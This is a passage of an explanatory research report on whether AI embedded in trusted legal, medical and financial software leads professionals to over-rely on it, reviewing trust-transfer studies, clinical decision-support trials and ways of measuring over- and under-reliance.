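# Does Embedding AI in Trusted Professional Software Change How Much Users Rely on It?

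## AI inside professional software, and the difference between trust and reliance

Professionals use generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request, in two forms. A standalone chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people open in its own app or website. Embedded AI is a generative feature that a software company adds to a product its customers already use for work. That existing product, such as Westlaw in legal research or Epic in health records, is the host software.

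Suppose a lawyer needs court decisions on when a landlord is liable for a bite by a tenant's dog. The lawyer asks both a chatbot and the AI inside a legal research platform, and each returns ten cases with one-sentence summaries of the decisions. A careful lawyer would read all twenty decisions. But this lawyer has used the platform for fifteen years, the firm pays for it, and its ordinary search has never returned a case that did not exist. It would be natural to be suspicious of the chatbot's list but paste the platform's into a brief without reading the decisions.

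Users may rely more on an AI inside software they already trust than on a standalone chatbot. If they do, it matters whether the embedded AI is accurate enough to justify the difference, and whether the usual safeguards, such as warnings and links to sources, still work on users who already feel safe. Few researchers have compared the two placements directly, so most of the evidence addresses only one part of the problem at a time.

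### What the products do in late 2026

In law, both long-established American research platforms changed their AI products this year. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, released a rebuilt CoCounsel Legal in the United States in August. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), a lawyer describes a problem in ordinary language, and the system plans the work, searches Westlaw and produces a draft. Vendors call such a system an agent because it carries out a chain of steps toward a goal instead of returning one reply. One component proposes facts, arguments and authorities for a court brief. Another answers up to 100 questions about each of up to 10,000 documents and arranges the answers in a table. A full table would have a million cells, too many for a lawyer to check one by one.

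LexisNexis, the main rival, replaced Lexis+ AI with a broader platform in February, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis launches Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026). By May, the chief executive of its legal business was telling customers they needed "one trusted environment" rather than another disconnected tool, according to LexisNexis.

Hospitals have gone at least as far. Epic holds 43.7% of the market for health record software in acute care, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reported that the company now offers 120 AI features. Those for clinicians are called Art. Before a visit, Art summarizes the patient's record, and Epic reported in February that clinicians were using these summaries more than 16 million times a month. During the visit, a charting feature uses the conversation in the room to draft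 the clinician's note and queue orders for approval. Afterwards, Art can draft a plain-language explanation of the test results. In September, Epic described one Texas health system using it this way.

Art also drafts replies to messages from patients. According to WashU IT, the technology office of Washington University in St. Louis, the software prepares a reply from the incoming message and relevant parts of the record, and a member of the care team must review, edit or discard it before anything goes out. Nobody has to ask for the draft. *Move over chatbots*, a TechRadar article by a cofounder of the sales-software company Gong, presents this as the great advantage of embedded AI, since a chatbot responds only when asked and an embedded feature can offer a suggestion unprompted. That is a vendor's argument, but the difference is real. It also has a drawback, because a clinician who opens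 a message and finds a finished reply sees the AI's version before forming their own.

Finance is less settled. Bloomberg announced ASKB, a conversational interface for its Terminal, on February 23, according to Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026). Traders and analysts can ask about a company in ordinary language instead of typing Terminal commands. The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal* reports that the answers draw on filings, news and research, cite their sources, and include query code when a question requires data analysis. In April, ASKB was still a test version open to roughly a third of the Terminal's 375,000 users, according to a WIRED account carried in Slashdot's *The Bloomberg Terminal Is Getting an AI Makeover*.

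Tax software is moving the same way. Thomson Reuters extended CoCounsel's agents across its tax and compliance products in November, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Brings CoCounsel Agentic AI to the Tax and Compliance Products*. For ordinary taxpayers, Intuit launched a filing service inside Credit Karma, an app many people know for checking their credit score. AI tools assist the user before, during and after filing, and the service can fill in parts of the return from financial data it already holds, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing*.

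The two routes have started to overlap. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare now connects to Epic, and *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) collects five health system leaders' reactions. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic's own agents can now perform tasks in other companies' applications. A lawyer can also call up CoCounsel from inside Claude to get research drawn from Westlaw.

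### The same models behind different screens

Many embedded features run on the same models that power the chatbots. Thomson Reuters (2026) said in March that Anthropic's Claude supplies reasoning "at the foundation layer" of CoCounsel. An earlier version used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Thomson Reuters brings agentic AI to legal workflows*. In late 2025, LexisNexis let users of its general assistant pick a model from a list that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Bloomberg combines commercial models with open-weight ones, whose makers publish them for others to run.

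One exception is Thomson, a model that Thomson Reuters trained itself. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal — August 2026 Releases* (2026) names it as the default for the feature that fills in those very large tables. Still, when a professional distrusts ChatGPT but trusts the AI in their office software, the two may well run on closely related models.

The host software mostly contributes source material. On its own, a language model composes an answer from patterns it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first searches a chosen database for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with links to the source. In Vanderbilt Health's patient portal, for example, an assistant built on an OpenAI model helps patients write fuller messages to their doctors. The hospital supplies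 its own triage protocols and nursing guidelines with every question, so that the assistant asks patients roughly what a Vanderbilt nurse would ask. Chatbots can do something similar by searching the web, so a large part of the difference between them and embedded AI is the quality of the database.

Retrieval prevents some hallucinations better than others, although vendors present it as a cure. A hallucination is AI output that states something false, or that cites a source that does not exist or does not support the claim. If every citation has to match a record in Westlaw, an invented case is much less likely to get through. A real case cited for something the court never decided is harder to prevent, because the model still has to choose among the passages and restate them.

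Epic's summary tool can make errors even when it has the right document, according to an evaluation at UC San Diego Health. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of real patient records. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when the cardiology note graded it as severe. Only five comments reported errors of this type, while 46 reported missing information. For instance, one summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it covered mentioned this. Links to sources help readers check what a summary says, but don't show them what it has left out.

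### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the AI will perform well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user then accepts, edits, checks or rejects the output. In the earlier example of the lawyer and the platform's ten cases, suppose nine support the argument and the tenth is real but does not, because it concerns a dog that bit its own owner. The lawyer's decision on each case falls into one of four cells.

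| | Lawyer uses the case | Lawyer drops the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The case supports the argument** | Calibrated reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The case does not support it** | Over-reliance | Calibrated reliance |

Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right. A lawyer who keeps the nine good cases and drops the tenth shows calibrated reliance on all ten. Researchers have formulas that reduce a table of these outcomes to a score, but the four cells are enough to explain the idea.

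Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Our lawyer would normally read a decision before citing it. If the lawyer skips the reading because the AI has given a one-sentence account of the case, that is automation bias, even in the nine cases where skipping does no harm. Over-reliance is the bad result in the tenth case, where the same habit does cause harm.

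Trust and reliance often move together, but either can be high while the other is low. A lawyer may think the platform's AI is excellent and still read every case it cites, because a judge will ask about them. Another may think it is mediocre and still paste in its whole list of cases when a filing is due within the hour. Research on AI-drafted replies to patients hints at a similar gap. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. Evaluators often rated the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, or better. Yet in live trials, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they did use. The evaluators and the clinicians in the trials were mostly different people, so this isn't a clean test, but it is enough reason not to assume that a favorable rating predicts use.

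Nor is high trust a fault in itself. Take some invented figures. The embedded AI gets 98 citations in 100 right and the chatbot gets 80. One lawyer accepts everything from the embedded AI, and 2 bad citations reach the brief. A second lawyer, using the chatbot, checks half of its citations at random and catches every error in that half. On average 10 bad citations still get through. The trusting lawyer has the cleaner brief. Now let the embedded AI be no better than the chatbot, at 80 in 100. The trusting lawyer passes on 20 bad citations and the wary one still passes on 10. The first lawyer did exactly the same thing both times, and whether it was sensible depended on the accuracy of the tool. (Even 2 in 100 may be too many, if one false citation is enough to anger a court.)

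Greater reliance on embedded AI is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the AI is, and the product's name is weak evidence of accuracy. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a dispute over the accuracy of medical AI. Researchers at NYU Langone tested three general models against two specialist tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and the AI in the reference work UpToDate. The general models did better on two standard benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real physician queries, where physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging contaminated test data and a conflict of interest. A later study put OpenEvidence ahead, but vendors' accuracy claims need independent testing, and the company had helped run that study.

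Users can rarely run such tests themselves, and they can't learn much from the interface. Thomson Reuters concedes in *The AI value gap*, an article promoting its own AI, that the interface "often looks identical regardless of what's underneath." Users can, however, see the name of the host product. In the CoCounsel launch announcement, a litigator at the firm Polsinelli says of the product: "Its grounding in Westlaw gives me confidence that the research is authoritative." Thomson Reuters chose that quotation to sell software, so it is poor evidence of how lawyers in general think. But it does show the kind of inference that embedding encourages, in which users judge what an AI writes about a database by the quality of the database itself.

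### Evidence from models since replaced

Much of the research on these tools describes systems that are now outdated. The UC San Diego evaluation appeared in January 2026, but the physicians gave their comments in August and September 2024, on a tool running the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. That version could handle 8,192 tokens, or very roughly 6,000 words, including both the notes and the summary. Twenty-seven of the comments concerned this limit; one physician complained that it had restricted the summary to two notes. In the evaluation, Kahl and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1 can handle 400,000 tokens. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports a trial at a large Dutch academic hospital that also used GPT-4, in the spring of 2024. In law, any test of Lexis+ AI concerns a product that LexisNexis has since replaced.

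Error rates from such studies go out of date quickly. A figure from 2024 is weak evidence of how often the same vendor's AI is wrong today, and it may be too high or too low if the company has rebuilt the whole product. Some weaknesses will have gone with the old model, probably including its small input limit, but others may remain. The kidney transplant was in the notes the model received, so a larger input would not by itself have put it in the summary.

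Findings about how people behave may stay valid longer than findings about the tools. Whether a lawyer opens a cited case depends on the deadline, how many clicks it takes and what the firm expects, and a new model changes none of these. This applies best to experiments in which researchers plant a known mistake in the AI's output and count how many users notice it, because the researchers set the error rate. But it is only a presumption. As tools improve, users run into fewer errors, and people who seldom find a mistake may stop looking. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot than an invented case name. In addition, the older studies mostly watched people deal with a single answer or draft. An agent that plans the research, chooses the authorities and writes the brief before anyone looks leaves its user far more to check, with fewer natural points at which to stop and do it.

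## Deciding what is compared: the parts of embedding

The lawyer in the dog-bite example had several reasons to trust the platform's list of cases more than the chatbot's. "Embedded" covers at least six changes, and each could affect reliance separately.

| What changes | Likely effect on reliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted name | Up | Users carry over their good experience of the older product |
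| A specialist label | Up | People expect a tool made for one field to be better at it |
| A place in the workflow | Up for finished drafts, down for frequent alerts | Accepting a draft saves work, but people learn to dismiss interruptions |
| Access to records or a curated database | Up | Answers fit the case better and are often more accurate, so some of the extra reliance is deserved |
| Different warnings | Up if they are less visible, down if they are more visible | Users cannot act on a warning they do not notice |
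| Approval by an employer | Up | Users assume that somebody has already checked the tool |

The evidence for these predictions comes mostly from older technology, and it is much better for some rows than for others.

### How users judge a system they cannot test

Trust transfer happens when people extend their trust in a familiar source, such as a brand or an institution, to something new attached to it. The idea comes from research in marketing and e-commerce, and *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to generative AI. On this account, people who have not yet tried a new product use their trust in an older one as a shortcut, and more trust carries over when the two do similar tasks. If so, a lawyer who has always used a platform to find cases would trust its AI more for finding cases than for drafting a client letter.

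That similarity can mislead users. An ordinary search and an AI may both return a list of cases, but the AI also summarizes the decisions and can misstate them, which the search cannot. Fifteen years of good results from the search are therefore weak evidence that the AI's summaries are accurate. The theory also implies that the host's name should matter most before users have any experience of the AI itself. Sun and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in China and the United States to build a trust questionnaire, so their results don't show how much trust users transfer from a host product to the AI.

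Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, propose a more general account, the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. Users cannot directly observe how trustworthy a system is, so they infer it from cues, such as a published accuracy figure, a few answers they have checked, a colleague's opinion or a company's logo. Suppose a vendor has tested its legal AI and found one citation in ten unsound. That figure is a highly relevant cue, but it helps the lawyer only if the vendor makes it available and the lawyer notices it and gives it proper weight. The lawyer is unlikely to notice it if it sits behind a faint link. Research that Schlicker and colleagues review also suggests that lay people give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests, so three good answers may influence the lawyer more than the vendor's figure.

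Schlicker and colleagues classify a brand's popularity as one of the less relevant cues. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) warns about "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues," which shape people's trust without reflecting the system's quality. The name of a legal research platform is a partly relevant cue, since it is better evidence that a cited case exists than that the case supports the argument.

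An employer's approval is a secondary cue because it comes from someone else's assessment of the system. Such cues save time, but the other person may have had different standards. A law firm's managers might approve an AI because it is cheap and keeps client files confidential. An associate might then take the approval to mean that the citations are sound, even though nobody checked them. When Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues applied the model, they found that third parties' involvement in developing and testing an AI system strongly influenced how people judged it.

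The model is a useful checklist, and *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) builds on it to compare a university's chatbot with ChatGPT. But the model does not estimate how much any one cue matters, so experiments are needed to measure that.

### Specialist labels

Experiments on specialist labels come close to isolating one part of embedding. *The Media Equation*, a textbook chapter by Griffin, describes a 1996 study by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Glenn Leshner. Every participant watched the same two tapes, one of news stories and one of clips from television comedies. Half watched both on a set labeled "News and Entertainment Television." The others watched the news on a set labeled "News Television" and the comedies on one labeled "Entertainment Television." People who used the specialist sets rated the news as more important and informative, and the comedies as somewhat funnier. They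 also rated the picture higher for clarity and color.

Koh and Sundar (2010) ran two later experiments on online wine shopping. *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media* tested 140 participants with either a specialist or a generalist web agent, a program that acts as a source of information on the site. The specialist agent raised trust in the agent, the website and the product descriptions. *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents* tested 124 people under one of eight combinations, in which the agent, the site and the computer could each be a specialist or a generalist. Specialization affected both trust and decision time, and some of the effects depended on the combination, but each group had only about 15 people.

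A label alone can apparently raise people's opinion of identical content, at least when little is at stake, since no participant in these experiments had to answer to a judge. The researchers measured ratings, trust and decision times, so the results do not show whether a specialist label makes people accept false content.

### Whether trust spreads between parts of one system

If embedding works through the host's reputation, trust has to pass from one part of a system to another. Automation researchers have studied something similar. They distinguish system-wide trust, where users treat several automated aids as one unit, from component-specific trust, where users judge each aid on its own record.

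Participants in experiments by Keller and Rice (*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, 2009) and by Rice and Geels (2010) watched aviation gauges with the help of several aids, one of them faulty. They lost trust in the faulty aid and, to a lesser extent, in the reliable ones, according to a review by Lopez, Watkins and Pak (*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, 2022). Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, 2013) used eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven were always right. The faulty aid reduced participants' dependence on the seven perfect ones, and its false alarms had a larger effect than its missed failures.

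Distrust may spread from machines to people. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 people in the United States and India to imagine a flight on which the automated oxygen-mask system had failed. Imagining the failure lowered their trust in unrelated devices on the aircraft and in the people involved in the flight, from the pilot to the airline's chief executive. Participants' emotions helped to explain the effect. However, the failure was imaginary, and participants did not have to act on their opinions.

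Lopez and colleagues then tried to stop the spread. They had 82 students control the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different voice for each room. For 12 rounds the automation worked perfectly. For the next 48, the living room's automation was only 60% reliable, and the assistant announced each failure. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

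| Average trust, before → after | Living room (became faulty) | Other three rooms (always reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| One voice for the house | 47 → 21 | 46 → 65 |
| A separate voice for each room | 45 → 24 | 45 → 42 |

Students lost trust only in the faulty room when the rooms had separate voices, so separate identities might serve as a safeguard. When the rooms shared one voice, trust in the reliable rooms changed too, but it went up. The reliable rooms may have looked better beside a bad one, or the students may have been correcting ratings that were too low, since they had given perfect automation less than 50 points at the start.

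The effect on the students' behavior is less clear. In the one-voice group, average use of the reliable rooms' automation rose from about 34% of rounds to 51%, while in the other group it hardly changed. But Lopez and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the number of voices on use. With 41 students in each group, the experiment may have been too small to show whether there is one.

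These findings do not establish that a good platform raises trust in its new AI. Most of them concern distrust spreading from an aid that visibly fails, and a failure is more striking than another uneventful day with a search engine. The voice experiment contains some evidence against such a rise. The faulty living-room assistant shared its voice with the assistants in three rooms that made no errors, and its trust score still fell to 21, about as low as when it had a voice of its own. But that assistant acknowledged every error. An AI that misstates a court decision gives no such notice, so its host's reputation could sustain trust in it for much longer.

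Experience may also affect whether users' trust in one part of a system spreads to the rest. In older studies by Lee and Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant over several days, and a fault in one subsystem did not reduce their trust in the others. Lopez and colleagues note that most of the experiments that found system-wide trust used students with less than an hour's practice. A lawyer who has used a platform for fifteen years may be better at telling its parts apart. The specialist wine agent that raised trust in the whole website is some evidence that good opinion can spread too, but embedding depends on trust spreading from the host to the feature, and in that study it spread from the feature to the host.

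A direct test would have people use a reliable tool for a long time and then add a new AI feature, under the tool's name for half of them and under an unfamiliar name for the rest. Researchers would have to measure trust and reliance before the AI made any visible mistake.

### Advice that appears unasked

Workflow position has been tested in more trials than the other five parts, because hospitals used computerized decision support long before generative AI. Such software applies rules to a patient's data and recommends, for example, a test or a different dose. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 70 studies and found that the software improved practice in nearly 70% of them. Improvement was more likely when the advice appeared as part of the normal workflow, came at the time and place of the decision, and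 recommended an action.

*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), a larger review covering 162 randomized trials, found almost the opposite. Systems that showed advice inside electronic records or order-entry software were less likely to improve care than standalone programs, with an odds ratio of 0.37. If standalone programs succeeded in 75 trials out of 100 (odds of 3 to 1), embedded systems would succeed in about 53 (odds of about 1.1 to 1). Automatic advice did not predict success either. Roshanov and colleagues suggest that clinicians who see too many alerts stop reading them, and they cite estimates that clinicians override as many as 96% of alerts. Users could easily ignore a warning about AI errors for the same reason if their software already shows many warnings.

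In *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), including Roshanov, collected 66 trials that directly compared decision support with and without a given feature. When advice appeared automatically instead of on request, clinicians' adherence to recommended practice was 22.2 percentage points higher, the median of three studies. Tailoring advice more closely to the patient raised adherence by 6.2 points in one trial, a result relevant to the value of access to records. Van de Velde and colleagues rate their certainty about the larger effect as low. They also explain why the earlier reviews could disagree. Those reviews compared whole systems across trials, which makes it hard to separate features that tend to occur together, so the effect of one feature can be attributed to another.

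Even advice built into existing software often goes unused. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians used decision support systems on only 34.2% of possible occasions, although 47 of the 55 studies they analyzed had tested software integrated into an existing system.

These trials mostly measured whether clinicians followed advice that its designers thought correct, so more adherence counted as a good result and over-reliance would have been hard to see. Roshanov and colleagues describe an exception, in which an alert inside an order-entry system warned prescribers against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a particular antibiotic. Prescribers dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% in a control group where pharmacists telephoned them. But the researchers stopped the trial because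 four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

An AI draft also takes more effort to ignore than an alert. A clinician can dismiss an alert with a click, but one who discards a drafted reply has to write another. Drafts should therefore be harder to resist, but clinicians seldom used drafted replies in some live trials, so this prediction needs testing.

### An experiment that separates name from position

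A factorial experiment varies two or more features independently, so that every combination occurs. To separate the effect of the platform's name from the effect of its place in the workflow, researchers could recruit lawyers who already use the platform and give them all the dog-bite question. Every lawyer would get the same ten cases and summaries, including the case that does not support the argument. The researchers would randomly assign whether the list carried the platform's name or a chatbot's and, independently, whether it was already in the draft brief when the lawyer opened it or appeared only on request. They would keep the layout, links and warnings the same, then count how many lawyers in each group kept the bad case.

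The table gives invented results for four possible worlds. Each figure is the percentage of lawyers who keep the bad case.

| What drives reliance | Chatbot's name, on request | Chatbot's name, unasked | Platform's name, on request | Platform's name, unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 20 | 20 | 45 | 45 |
| The position alone | 20 | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| Some of each | 20 | 35 | 30 | 45 |
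| Only the two together | 20 | 20 | 20 | 45 |

Comparing only the embedded product with the chatbot gives the outer two columns of figures, which are 20% and 45% in every world. This comparison therefore cannot distinguish the worlds, which call for different remedies. If the name alone is responsible, making the AI wait until a lawyer asks will not help, but if the harm comes only from the combination, changing either the name or the timing will be enough.

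The plain comparison can also miss effects that cancel out. Suppose the name adds 20 points, but the position takes 20 away because lawyers are tired of unrequested suggestions. The two products would look equally safe. Real products also give different answers, so fewer bad cases might reach the brief from one product only because its AI suggested fewer of them.

Separating the parts takes many participants. In the world where name and position both matter, the name adds 10 points. If each lawyer judges one bad case, detecting that effect takes about 680 lawyers at the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Testing whether the name adds 10 points more in one position than in the other takes roughly four times as many. Giving each lawyer several bad cases would reduce the number of lawyers needed, but a lawyer who catches one may start looking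 for others.

Keeping the answers identical also removes the benefit of a better database, which may be the best reason to rely on the embedded AI. Researchers could tell half of the lawyers that the answers came from a curated database, but that would measure only their trust in the database. Researchers also can't randomly assign people fifteen years of good experience with the software. Comparing long-standing users with new ones would help, though the two groups will also differ in age and seniority.

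A firm that has already bought the platform and wants to know whether to switch off unrequested drafts needs this design, because it has to vary the position alone. A firm choosing between two products will get the whole bundle either way, so comparing them on its own work may be enough.

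## Measuring reliance as well as trust

The dog-bite experiment would count how many lawyers keep a bad case. Most studies of AI at work use measures that are easier to collect, such as trust ratings or clicks on links. The best measures record what people do with a wrong output, which these easier measures mostly fail to capture.

### From questionnaires to usage logs

A questionnaire is the easiest way to measure trust. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. Frequent users averaged 3.43 and infrequent users 2.85. The researchers did not observe the students using ChatGPT, so the ratings don't show whether frequent users also accepted more of its mistakes.

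Trust only partly determines reliance, as Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation*. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on both and found that the correlation between them was, on average, quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. Users could therefore rate a product as much more trustworthy than its rivals in a survey while behaving much as they did before.

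Other experiments found similar gaps between trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, trust ratings explained only 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI. Within two of the experimental groups, participants who trusted the AI more followed it less. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants depended more on an aid as it improved and less as it got worse, but their trust ratings did not change.

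Asking people how often they check the AI's work comes closer to measuring behavior. But lawyers know they ought to read the cases they cite, and some will exaggerate how often they do. "Checking" can also mean anything from reading a whole decision to asking the AI whether it is sure. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes participants who hesitated over a false statement, questioned the chatbot about it and then used it anyway. Those participants could have truthfully reported that they had checked the statement.

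Usage logs don't depend on users' memories. Software can record how many drafts users accept and how heavily they edit them. But a draft may go unedited because it was correct, and a clinician who edits the greeting may still leave a wrong dose.

Acceptance rates also depend on what counts as an offer. Suppose a health record system automatically prepares 1,000 drafts, and clinicians open 200 of them and send 150. The acceptance rate is 15% if every prepared draft counts as an offer, but 75% if only opened drafts count. Chatbot users request every draft they get, so the 75% is probably the fairer figure to compare with a chatbot's rate. However, the chatbot's own log ends when the user copies the text into another program, so it doesn't record whether the draft was sent.

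Clicks on source links are better evidence of checking, but a lawyer may click and only glance at the source, or may not click because they already know the case. Click counts can also mislead when the products differ. A lawyer using the platform's AI opens a case through a link, and the platform logs the click. A lawyer using a chatbot may look up the same case in a separate research service, which the chatbot's log doesn't record, so the second lawyer would wrongly appear less careful. Links may also raise reliance among people who never open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how people check AI answers in real conversations, cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

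### Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance

None of these measures takes account of whether the output was right. Once researchers know that, they can calculate two rates:

Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

Under-reliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

Published studies do not all use the same denominator to calculate over-reliance, so a rate of 30% can mean different things in two papers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists one formula that gives over-reliance as a share of all cases in which the user and the AI first disagreed.

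A combined score can also hide what changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised participants' overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help participants catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

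### More over-reliance, fewer errors

The invented figures below show why over-reliance alone is not enough to tell which product is safer. Users of the standalone chatbot accept 80% of its correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones, while users of the embedded AI accept 95% and 60%. The last column keeps the embedded AI's acceptance rates but assumes it is no more accurate than the chatbot.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Standalone, 80% correct | Embedded, 90% correct | Embedded, 80% correct |
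|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 640 of 800 | 855 of 900 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (errors passed on) | 80 of 200 | 60 of 100 | 120 of 200 |
| All outputs accepted | 720 | 915 | 880 |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% | 5% |

Between the first two columns, acceptance rises from 720 with the chatbot to 915 with the embedded AI, and over-reliance rises from 40% to 60%. The embedded AI's users still pass on fewer errors, 60 compared with 80, because it makes half as many mistakes. If the two were equally accurate, the embedded AI's users would pass on 120 errors, 50% more than the chatbot's users.

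The number of errors users pass on is the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the over-reliance rate. Users of the embedded AI here let through wrong outputs one and a half times as often as chatbot users, so they pass on fewer errors only if their AI makes fewer than two-thirds as many mistakes. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, the embedded AI must be wrong less than about 13% of the time.

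Even with equal accuracy, the embedded users benefit from accepting 120 more right outputs than the chatbot's users, but they also accept 40 more wrong ones. Overall, they are worse off if one wrong output does more than three times as much harm as one right output does good. That is surely the case for a citation in a court brief, but it may not be for the wording of an internal email.

The comparison also assumes that both products make the same kinds of mistakes. If the embedded AI's errors are subtler, its users might miss 60% of them even if they trust the platform no more than they would trust a chatbot. Putting identical errors in both products removes this difference.

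The accuracy of people's final decisions is also ambiguous. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show this with a hypothetical case in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. An AI gives yes-or-no recommendations that are right 70% of the time, and people accept half of them at random, so half of their decisions are correct. One intervention makes people accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of which are right. Another makes them accept 90%, including all the wrong ones. Final accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, but with the first intervention people reject 40 correct recommendations out of every 100 they receive, and with the second they catch none of the AI's errors.

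### Comparing first and second answers

Sometimes a user who accepts a wrong answer from an AI would have given the same answer without it. Suppose an accountant mistakenly believes that an expense is deductible, and the AI agrees. The simple formula counts this as over-reliance, although the AI didn't change the accountant's answer.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this by asking people to answer alone, showing them the AI's advice and then letting them revise. They exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest. The table also includes weight of advice, a similar measure for numerical estimates.

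| Measure | Count or distance | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | Times the user switched to the AI's right answer | Times the user was wrong at first and the AI was right |
| Relative self-reliance | Times the user kept their own right answer | Times the user was right at first and the AI was wrong |
| Weight of advice | How far the user moved toward the advice | Distance from the first answer to the advice |

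Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% when participants saw only the AI's verdict, and 38.9% when the software also highlighted the words behind the verdict. Relative self-reliance stayed at about 70%. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in behavior.

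If an analyst forecasts revenue of $100 million, sees an AI forecast of $120 million and settles on $115 million, the weight of advice is 0.75, because the analyst moved $15 million of the $20 million difference. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies a related calculation to forecasters who saw recommendations from an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI" side by side. In their final forecasts, the enterprise AI had a weight of 0.37, the personal AI 0.28 and their own first forecast 0.35. These weights measure how much each source influenced the final forecasts, but whether the enterprise AI deserved the largest weight depends on how accurate each source was.

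Asking for a first answer also lets researchers test whether a good track record makes people easier to mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about science, logic and probability. In one experiment, participants discussed four questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, which argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth conversation, the assistant argued against an answer that the participant had confidently got right, whichever group they were in.

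| Share who gave up their right answer | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row is not statistically significant. The assistant's record affected reliance only when participants could see the results. At work, a lawyer may learn that a summary was wrong only if the other side objects. A study that reveals the right answer after every item therefore gives its participants training that most jobs don't provide.

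Asking users for their own answer before they see the AI's changes the situation under study, because embedded AI often shows a finished draft before the user has formed an opinion. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests that the extra step may have changed how its participants saw the advice.

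The method also works better for questions with one right answer than for letters or summaries. Raees and Papangelis point out that most existing measures come from tasks with one right answer. For drafted text, researchers can plant errors and have a control group do the same work without AI, to see which mistakes people would make anyway.

### Designing a test with seeded errors

Researchers call planted mistakes "seeded errors" and have put them in drafted replies to patients, for example, to see how many errors physicians missed. With this method, researchers know which outputs were wrong, which ordinary logs don't record.

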